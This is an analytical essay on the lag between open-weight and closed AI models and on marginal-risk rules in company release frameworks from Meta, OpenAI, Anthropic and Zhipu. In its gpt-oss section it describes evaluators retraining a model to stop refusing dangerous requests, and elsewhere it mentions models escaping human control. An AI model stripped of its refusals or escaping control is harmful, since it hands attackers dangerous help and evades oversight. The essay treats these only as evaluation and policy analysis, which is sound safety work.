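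Estimates of how far Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, trails closed models vary with the method used. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) puts it 3.4 months behind on a general index. AISI found it four months behind on 70 short cybersecurity tasks and almost seven behind on a long simulated attack. Cloutier and colleagues, using tests of work such as programming and research, matched it with a closed model from six months earlier. Someone defending the release of GLM-5.2 could cite the 3.4-month measurement, and a critic could cite the one of almost seven months.

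Some estimates also measure the lag only on the day an open model comes out. By Raschka's count, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights. No better open model had come out by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Averaging the lag over every day, rather than only over release days, includes this growth between releases.

The trend is harder to establish than the size of the gap. Cloutier and colleagues argue that the time open models need to catch up halves with each new era of AI. Open reasoning models took 8.5 months to match o1, while later open models built for longer tasks matched Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in 4.8 months and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in six. Three eras are too few to support a reliable forecast, and the comparison across 17 benchmarks found that the gap has grown since DeepSeek-R1. Cloutier and colleagues also acknowledge that they preferred Claude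 Fable 5 for their daily work, even though Kimi K3 beat it on their own tests.

The difference in ability can grow even when the lag in months stays the same. The best score on Epoch's index was about 159 in April 2026, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November. The best score therefore rose 15 points in less than seven months, about twice the earlier speed. Epoch sometimes revises its scores, so the comparison is rough. But if it is right, a four-month lag at the end of 2026 covered about as much progress as an eight-month lag had before.

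### Models that nobody outside has tested

All of these estimates measure the gap from when a closed model becomes available to the public or to testers, but its developer may have had it for much longer. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it, according to Cloutier and colleagues. It was another 16 months before anyone could download a model that scored higher, Llama 3.1 405B, so the gap measured from the end of GPT-4's training was almost two years.

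The same correction applies to Mythos. Cloutier and colleagues suppose that it finished training in mid-February 2026. If so, Anthropic had it for more than six months before the weights of GLM-5.3 came out, and for almost nine before those of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Epoch says its own figures may be too low, partly because it can score only models with enough public results, and leading laboratories sometimes withhold their best models for safety or commercial reasons.

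Open developers also test their models before publishing, so part of the difference cancels out in a comparison of the two groups' skill, but not in a decision about whether to release a model. A laboratory that has just finished training a model could publish the weights that week. If it doesn't, it has to count the public's wait from that week, not from the date when it would have started selling access.

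### How long an open leader stays ahead

For an open developer such as Moonshot, the relevant measure is how soon another developer will publish equally good weights, not the distance to the closed leaders. Fable 5.2's weights aren't available to download, so it can't make a new Kimi model redundant.

The table uses Epoch's May 2026 scores to work this out for five successive leaders. For each, it shows the open model with the best score at the time and the model from another developer that overtook it.

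| Open leader | Score | Overtaken by | Score | Days later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, May version (28 May 2025) | 142.2 | Alibaba's Qwen3-235B Thinking (25 July 2025) | 145.8 | 58 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 145.8 | DeepSeek-V3.2 (1 December 2025) | 146.5 | 129 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 146.5 | Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 (27 January 2026) | 148.2 | 57 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 148.2 | Zhipu's GLM-5.1 (7 April 2026) | 149.9 | 70 |
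| GLM-5.1 | 149.9 | Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 (20 April 2026) | 151.6 | 13 |

The average gap is 65 days. An open model that Epoch had not scored could have overtaken a leader sooner, so the true gaps may be shorter. These figures also leave out near-ties. Zhipu's GLM-5 came out 15 days after Kimi K2.5 and scored 146.6 against 148.2, a difference well within the margin of error. DeepSeek-V3.2 arguably already had an equal when it came out, since Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking had scored 145.6 in November.

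Later releases fit the pattern. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights in late July 2026, and Zhipu published GLM-5.3's about a month later. According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, the model beat Kimi K3 on many benchmarks with about a third of the parameters. Kimi K3.1 Pro then took the lead from GLM-5.3 after 68 days. A month after its release, no other developer had matched it.

These gaps are reasonable estimates of how much later an equivalent model would have appeared without the leader's release, because the rivals were probably not copying. Moonshot can't have built Kimi K2.6 in the 13 days after GLM-5.1 came out, and Zhipu must have been training GLM-5.3 before it could download Kimi K3. When the gap was longer, the rival had more time to borrow ideas from the leader's weights, so the wait without the leader's release might have been somewhat longer than the table shows.

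For general ability, the record supports the inevitability argument much better for open developers than for closed ones. Moonshot could have correctly said that the world would have something as good as Kimi K2.5 or Kimi K3 within one to three months, but OpenAI could not have said the same of GPT-4.

The argument is weaker for dangerous abilities, because models with similar general scores can differ greatly in what they can do in an attack. NIST, the American standards agency, gave Kimi K3 exploit-building tasks in which the worst outcome is full control of the target's computer. Kimi K3 achieved this in none of 41 attempts, while the most capable models managed 20 on average. Kimi K3 provided an open equivalent of GLM-5.2 for office work within weeks, but it was not equivalent to GLM-5.3 for hacking. According to Axios, Zhipu had trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities by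 letting it practise in controlled environments. Such an ability spreads only if another developer also decides to train a model for it.

### If one or two suppliers stopped

Very few companies produce these leading models. The four in the table, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu, are all Chinese. *How far behind is open-source AI?* counts 324 open models up to June 2026, only 23 of which set a new record for open weights. It also names MiniMax as another company publishing models close to the leaders.

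Some companies that could have made the inevitability argument true by releasing open equivalents have at times chosen not to. Epoch lists Meta's Muse Spark, from April 2026, as available only through an API. It scored 155.1, higher than any open model in the table, so Meta could have led the open field for a time by releasing it openly. Alibaba led that field in 2025, but Epoch lists its later Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as API-only too.

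The wait for an equivalent model depends on how many rivals could release one. Suppose three other developers could each match the leader in six months on average, and each has the same chance of finishing in each month that it is still working. The first match would then appear after two months on average. The average wait would rise to three months if one developer stopped publishing and six if two stopped, and no match would appear if all three stopped.

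Judging by the actual record, losing one company would have a smaller effect. Without Moonshot, DeepSeek-V3.2 would have led for 72 days instead of 57, until Zhipu's GLM-5 narrowly passed it on 11 February. Losing two companies would probably matter more, especially in cybersecurity. CAISI, the part of NIST that tests AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model in cybersecurity when it came out. AISI found that DeepSeek's V4-Pro did much worse than GLM-5.2 on the long simulated attack. Zhipu and Moonshot have since produced the two strongest open models for this work, and if both withheld their next models, it isn't clear who would replace them.

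The calculation also assumes that the companies decide separately, but if Beijing used its proposed export controls, one order could stop all four companies in the table. The best American alternative in December 2026 was Amazon's Ergo, released on December 1. Raschka puts it 177 days behind the closed leader, compared with 93 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The lag for new models would therefore roughly double, provided Amazon or another American company kept publishing.

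This dependence on China is fairly recent. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and at times by 14. Open models as a whole trailed by less than that in the earlier years because Meta was publishing its best work. A prediction in 2024 that Meta would always supply an open equivalent would have failed within two years, and the same prediction about Moonshot or Zhipu could fail too.

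### Training on closed models' answers

Some of the speed may come from distillation. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the American president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of improving Kimi K3 with answers from Anthropic's Fable. It adds that this might explain why Kimi K3 does well on programming and general knowledge but badly on cyberattacks, since Moonshot may have trained it mostly on Claude's answers about the first two subjects.

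That explanation is possible, but a developer that had never trained its model for hacking would get the same results. The dates also limit how much Fable 5 can have contributed. Anthropic released it in early June, the American government shut it down for 18 days soon afterwards, and Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in mid-July. Moonshot therefore had about three weeks of access, which is enough to refine a nearly finished model but hardly enough to account for the whole model. Moonshot could have used earlier Claude models for longer.

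Interconnects argues that GLM-5.3's progress is "really not a distillation story". Zhipu's training method supports this, because letting the model practise attacks produces its own training data. The Mythos case is weaker evidence for the same view. Only selected organisations could query Mythos Preview, so outsiders could not easily train on its answers. Open models still approached or matched it within five to seven months, about as fast as they had caught up with models that anyone could use. By June, however, Zhipu and Moonshot could have trained on Fable 5 instead.

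None of this evidence shows how many months distillation saves. Cloutier and colleagues treat it as one of several ways rivals learn what a leading laboratory has done, alongside working out its methods and reproducing them. Distillation probably saves the most time on abilities that show up clearly in a model's answers, and the least where the closed model refuses to answer.

Distillation would affect the argument differently for open and closed developers. If Zhipu and Moonshot both learn from American models, each can catch up without the other's weights, which makes it more plausible that one would have matched the other's release anyway. But if the American laboratories prevented distillation, both Chinese companies would slow down, and the two-month gaps of 2025 and 2026 would be a poor guide to the next gap.

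## Is "no worse than what is already available" a sound rule for release?

In 2026 Moonshot could reasonably predict that a rival would soon match its model, but companies' written release rules seldom depend on such forecasts. Most compare a new model with what people can already use. If the new model is no more dangerous, its marginal risk (the risk it adds to a chosen baseline) is close to zero, which counts in favour of release. This is the inevitability argument applied to cases where an equivalent model is already out. Whether the argument holds depends on which baseline the company picks and how much added risk it is willing to overlook.

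### The framework behind the comparison

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a six-step framework for the comparison. An assessor first describes a specific threat, such as criminals using an open model to write fraudulent emails. The assessor then works out how much of this harm people could do without open models, and how well existing defences, such as spam filters, deal with it. Next, the assessor examines the evidence of how much harm open models add and judges how easily defenders could cope with it. Finally, the assessor states the assumptions behind the conclusion and what remains uncertain.

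Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues think that comparing an open model's risks with those of existing technology disciplines the debate, because critics and supporters of open models had often been answering different questions. A researcher who shows that an open model gives dangerous advice about viruses has described a threat, but hasn't shown that the model adds to it, since a search engine might give the same advice. A supporter who replies that everything is on the internet anyway is making a claim about existing risk that others can check. They found that earlier studies of misuse had covered different steps in assessing risk and made different assumptions. For several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons, they judged the research too limited to show how much risk open models added.

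Comparing a model with what is already available does not always favour release. One analysis of two cases judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws but considerable for fake sexual images of real people, which open image models had made much easier to produce. The first judgement soon became outdated. By the autumn of 2026 an open model, GLM-5.3, could build working attacks on Firefox, so an assessor would have to repeat the comparison.

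### Released models and expected ones

An assessor can download a released model and test it, but can only guess at a model that a rival is expected to release. Including the expected model in the baseline distorts the result even if the guess is right. Suppose existing open models contribute 100 units of harm a month, a new model would raise this to 150, and a rival will release its equal in six months. Releasing the new model now adds 50 units a month until the rival's release, or 300 in total. The delay formula includes those 300 units, but an assessor who uses the rival's expected model as the baseline would conclude that the new model adds no harm.

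*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) leaves open whether companies should count models that are expected but not yet released, but warns that each company might then behave recklessly because it thinks its competitors will. A rule that counted them would write the pessimistic expectation from the two-developer game into the company's policy.

Anthropic's policy has moved toward this rule. Its first version, from 2023, left other companies' language models out of the baseline to avoid a race to the bottom. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) records that this version allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency". From October 2024 Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of its danger thresholds without equivalent protection, or was "on track to imminently pass" it. "Imminently" limits how far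 ahead Anthropic could look, but it could still lower its safeguards because of a model that did not yet exist. It also promised that in such a case it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to reduce it. That version was still in force in October 2025.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI made one of the best-documented comparisons of this kind before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Because people can retrain an open model, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tested retrained versions as well as the one OpenAI meant to publish. They trained the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing dangerous requests, then made it as capable as they could in biology and in cybersecurity. They had in mind the kind of attacker a release helps most, one with technical skill and millions of dollars' worth of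 computing who still could not build such a model from scratch.

The researchers compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with three leading open models: the May version of DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "high" danger level, which in biology means a model could give novices meaningful help to create known threats. The researchers used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to represent an attacker who gets past its safeguards. The table gives the biology results for the retrained gpt-oss.

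| Compared with | Tests | Result for the retrained gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | Four used by OpenAI | One point better on one, worse on three |
| o3 | Four run with SecureBio, a non-profit | About equal on average |
| The three open models | Four used by OpenAI | Clearly better on one, slightly better than DeepSeek-R1 on another, level with at least one rival on two |
| DeepSeek-R1 with web browsing | Four run with SecureBio | About 3 to 5 points better |

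Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capability available from open models, but would not significantly advance the frontier. In cybersecurity, too, the retrained model did worse than o3. They write that the findings "contributed to our decision to openly release gpt-oss". OpenAI also weighed threats, available safeguards and other evidence.

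The results support the release in two ways. The comparison with DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen suggests that gpt-oss added little, which is a form of the inevitability argument. The comparison with o3 suggests that gpt-oss was below OpenAI's danger level, which is a stronger reason because it would hold even if no other open model existed. But showing only that gpt-oss was no better than o3 would not have been enough, because o3 is a closed model and OpenAI still controls access to it.

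When comparing gpt-oss with other open models, the researchers retrained gpt-oss for harm but did not retrain its rivals. They therefore probably erred on the side of caution, underestimating what an attacker could already do and overestimating what gpt-oss would add. But models with similar scores can differ in how easy they are to run. The larger gpt-oss has about 120 billion parameters, compared with 671 billion for DeepSeek-R1 and about a trillion for Kimi K2. A model that gives the same dangerous help on cheaper hardware makes that help available to more people.

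The baseline also changed during the work. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for SecureBio to include in its comparison with the best open models, so the comparison was partly out of date within weeks.

### Company rules in 2026

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, which describe how they will handle severe risks from their models. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of these frameworks, those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, referred in some way to competitors' models. Google DeepMind, for example, might relax the security of a model that was not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security.

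Meta made this comparison central to its 2025 framework. A model reached the highest danger level, "critical", only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, meaning that the scenario would not occur "without this particular model". Taken literally, this has the odd result that if two companies each released a model that lets a novice build a biological weapon, neither model would be critical, because the novice could use the other. Parfit's two killers could each make the same excuse, since the other's bullet would have killed the man anyway.

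Meta replaced most of this test on 8 April 2026, when it published *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, a model is now "high" risk if deploying it could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophic scenario, which more than one model can do. Meta may deploy such a model only with safeguards that reduce the risk to "moderate or lower". The phrase "uniquely enable" now appears only in one of the two ways a model can reach the critical level. Meta also limits the framework to outcomes that people could not achieve without general-purpose AI, so the existence of a rival's chatbot no longer makes Meta's own model seem harmless. Meta still tests comparable models from other companies, mainly to anticipate risks and put its results in context.

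Meta also loosened a commitment, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), to "stop development" of a critical model whose risk it could not reduce. It now allows development to continue if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels".

The new rules matter for Meta's return to open models. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), dated 9 July, found that the model reached the high level before safeguards, though not for the risk of humans losing control of it. Meta released it after adding protections. A month later, Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) reported that Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, and was presenting open models as a way to challenge DeepSeek and Moonshot. For an open release, Meta's framework requires the company to consider attackers who can retrain the model.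 Safeguards that were good enough for an online service may therefore be inadequate for a download, and under the main test Meta could not compensate for this by citing an equivalent Chinese model.

OpenAI's rule about rivals works differently. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), OpenAI announced that it might adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would do so only if it first rigorously confirmed that the situation had changed, publicly acknowledged the adjustment, judged that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and kept its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. OpenAI (May 2026) described the framework that contains this rule as still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

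This rule is stricter than one based on expected models because it requires confirming what has happened. The last condition also limits its use for open releases. If a rival has published dangerous weights with easily removed safeguards, OpenAI could hardly publish similar weights and call its own safeguards more protective. It could more easily relax the limits on a model that stays on its servers. An open model might meet the condition if dangerous material were left out of its training data, because a user can't restore that knowledge simply by switching off refusals. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, consider such filtering one of the most durable defences available. But OpenAI had roughly halved some of the biological material in gpt-oss's training data, and Wallace and colleagues found that this made little difference to what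 the model could do.

Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to OpenAI's provision as soon as it appeared. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can apply such rules reliably. A company would have to establish how capable a rival's model is, whether the rival's safeguards are weaker, and whether relaxing its own would leave the total risk unchanged. Rivals keep some safeguards secret, and companies struggle to measure even their own. A company that would save money by finding its rival careless may also be biased toward that conclusion. Testing a rival's model is much easier when its weights are public, so open models are easier to compare than closed ones.

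### Ten small increases

A company can apply the comparison honestly every time and still help make the world much more dangerous. Suppose companies may release any open model that raises the risk of some disaster by no more than 5% over the most dangerous model already available. If ten models in succession each add exactly 5%, every one passes, but the risk ends up about 63% higher than at the start (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). At the pace of 2025 and early 2026, when a new open model took the lead about every 65 days, ten such steps would take less than two years.

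If each new model is judged against a baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available, each can look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. This is the "boiling frog" objection, named after the proverbial frog that does not notice the water heating up. Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, distinguish this baseline from one without modern AI. They found that developers were inconsistent about which one they were using. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) similarly warns that companies may gradually come to treat intolerable risks as normal.

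Tests like OpenAI's could easily miss small increases in danger from one model to the next. Wallace and colleagues found that some differences between gpt-oss and its rivals were too small to distinguish from chance. If each new model is slightly more dangerous than the last, and no single test is precise enough to detect the change, ten assessors in a row can truthfully report no significant increase.

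The objection is to ignoring small increases. If each of the ten models added nothing, the risk at the end would be the same as at the start. The companies resemble Glover's bandits, who each took one bean from every plate and felt they had hurt no one. How much a 63% rise matters also depends on where it starts. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends stating the added risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths matters far more than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths, which are very rare.

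Using the most dangerous available model as the baseline also lets one careless developer lower the standard for everyone. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects a baseline that includes every available model, because models without adequate safeguards are already widespread. European transport regulators require a new system to be "globally at least as good" as the existing state of the art. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites this principle as a precedent for marginal risk, but it permits no increase in danger and makes existing good practice the minimum.

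Comparing developers with one another also makes each look least dangerous when the total risk is greatest. Williams and colleagues give the example of a model with a 1% chance of escaping human control. A second model like it would nearly double the risk, to 1.99%, so the first model's existence is almost no excuse for releasing the second. In the online discussion of *Marginal Risk is BS*, an essay that attacks the concept, one participant imagines three developers who are each independently 80% likely to cause a catastrophe. Any two of them make a catastrophe 96% likely, and the third raises this to 99.2%. Each can therefore say that, given the other two, it adds only about three percentage points to the risk.

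### Fixed baselines, ceilings and shared tests

A company can prevent the gradual drift by fixing the baseline. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements, does this for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the second of three risk tiers if it gives novices meaningful help compared with "tools available in 2021", before ChatGPT. Rivals' releases cannot raise that baseline. In the example of ten releases, a limit of 25% above the starting level would allow the first four models, which together add 22%, but not the fifth, which would bring the increase to 28%.

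A fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2021, is good for tracking total risk but poor for judging what one release would change. Over time, more models will give people substantial help compared with those tools, including models much weaker than ones anyone can already download. Withholding one of these weaker models would not reduce the risk to its 2021 level. A company should therefore compare its model with both the fixed baseline and what is already available, and publish both comparisons.

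Absolute ceilings go further, because they set an acceptable level of risk without comparing it to anything else. Ziosi and colleagues note that American aviation standards require failures that would prevent a safe landing to happen no more than about once in a billion flight-hours. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. Nobody can yet estimate an AI model's danger that precisely, so AI companies mostly judge it by the model's abilities, such as building a working attack without human help.

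Tse and colleagues combine ceilings with comparison in a framework written for Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Zhipu (under its newer name, Z.AI). They recommend the most intensive testing for open models that exceed the best closed ones, standard testing for those that equal them, and lighter measures for those well below. Comparison alone would quickly weaken the standard, because a model that hacks as well as Mythos Preview, which was at the frontier in April 2026, will eventually be well below the frontier but just as dangerous. Tse and colleagues therefore add "red lines" for abilities such as cyberattack and biological weapons, and recommend suspending the release of any model that crosses one. They also cite the warning in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that small increases can compound, and want developers to review the cumulative trend regularly. Zhipu's support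 for the framework is notable because the company publishes some of the strongest open models, although the document does not bind it to any particular decision.

Even an absolute ceiling limits the risk from each model, not the total risk from all models together. If aircraft fail once in a billion flight-hours, ten times as many flight-hours will produce ten times as many failures. To limit the total, governments or companies acting together would have to track how many models of each kind are in use.

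If companies shared a baseline, the same model would not look safe to one and dangerous to another. Williams and colleagues report that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned of "risk creep" and suggested that companies align their practices. For open models, the shared baseline could be a list of released models that one laboratory had retrained and tested in the same way, which would correct the imbalance in OpenAI's study. This would make comparisons fairer and harder to manipulate. But a shared baseline can rise as steadily as a private one unless the companies also hold it constant or set a ceiling.

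The table shows how much a rival's release can affect the outcome under each rule.

| Rule | What the company compares the model with | Effect of a rival's equivalent model |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2025 | The world without this particular model | Can keep the model below the critical level |
| Meta, April 2026 | Mainly a world without general-purpose AI | Little, except in part of the critical level |
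| OpenAI, provision on rivals | A rival's high-risk system with weaker safeguards | May lower the safeguards, under four conditions |
| OpenAI, biological and chemical tier | Tools available in 2021 | None |
| Tse and colleagues | Existing tools and the best closed models | May reduce testing, but does not excuse crossing a red line |

### When a release adds nothing

Supporters of ceilings and fixed baselines need to acknowledge that these rules can block releases that would do good and add no harm. Suppose a dangerous open model is already available and nobody can recall it. Another developer has a model that is equally useful to criminals but much better at translating between African languages. Under an absolute ceiling, the developer must withhold it. That would deprive people of translations they need without protecting anyone, because criminals could still use the first model.

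This is the best argument for judging releases by marginal risk. It is strongest when the new model is no more dangerous than existing ones but better in other ways, since a model that only matched them would add no benefit. Kimi K3, a strong general model that was much worse at hacking than GLM-5.3, comes close to this. Releasing a similar model now gives attackers little that they could not already get.

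It is hard to know whether a release really adds no harm. Williams and colleagues list three conditions for this to be true of misuse: criminals already know about the existing dangerous model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using the two models together. Each condition can fail. A release by a famous company may reach people who had never heard of the existing model, or criminals may use one model to plan an attack and the other to write the code because each is better at that task. In the translation example, the release still does more good than harm if these effects add 2 units of harm a month, but not if they add 10.

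Accidental harm differs from deliberate misuse because it depends on how many people use a model, not on whether a determined person can find one. If a chatbot sometimes encourages suicidal users, a second chatbot with the same fault can harm people who would never have tried the first. The second adds no harm only if all its users would otherwise have used something equally bad. A developer can therefore sometimes show that its model does not add to the risk of bioweapons, but still lack that defence for the model's harm to its own users.

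Courts may not accept the defence even for harm that would have happened anyway. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker who develops a fatal cancer after working in five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough to cause it. No single mine's precautions would have saved the worker, yet some legal systems would hold all five operators liable. The operators could have saved the worker if enough of them had taken precautions, and AI companies still deciding whether to publish equally dangerous models could likewise prevent harm if enough of them held back. Withholding the translation model would protect nobody, so the asbestos case doesn't show that releasing it would be wrong. Marginal risk is therefore a much better defence for a company that releases a model after an equally dangerous one is already public than for one of several companies about to release such models.
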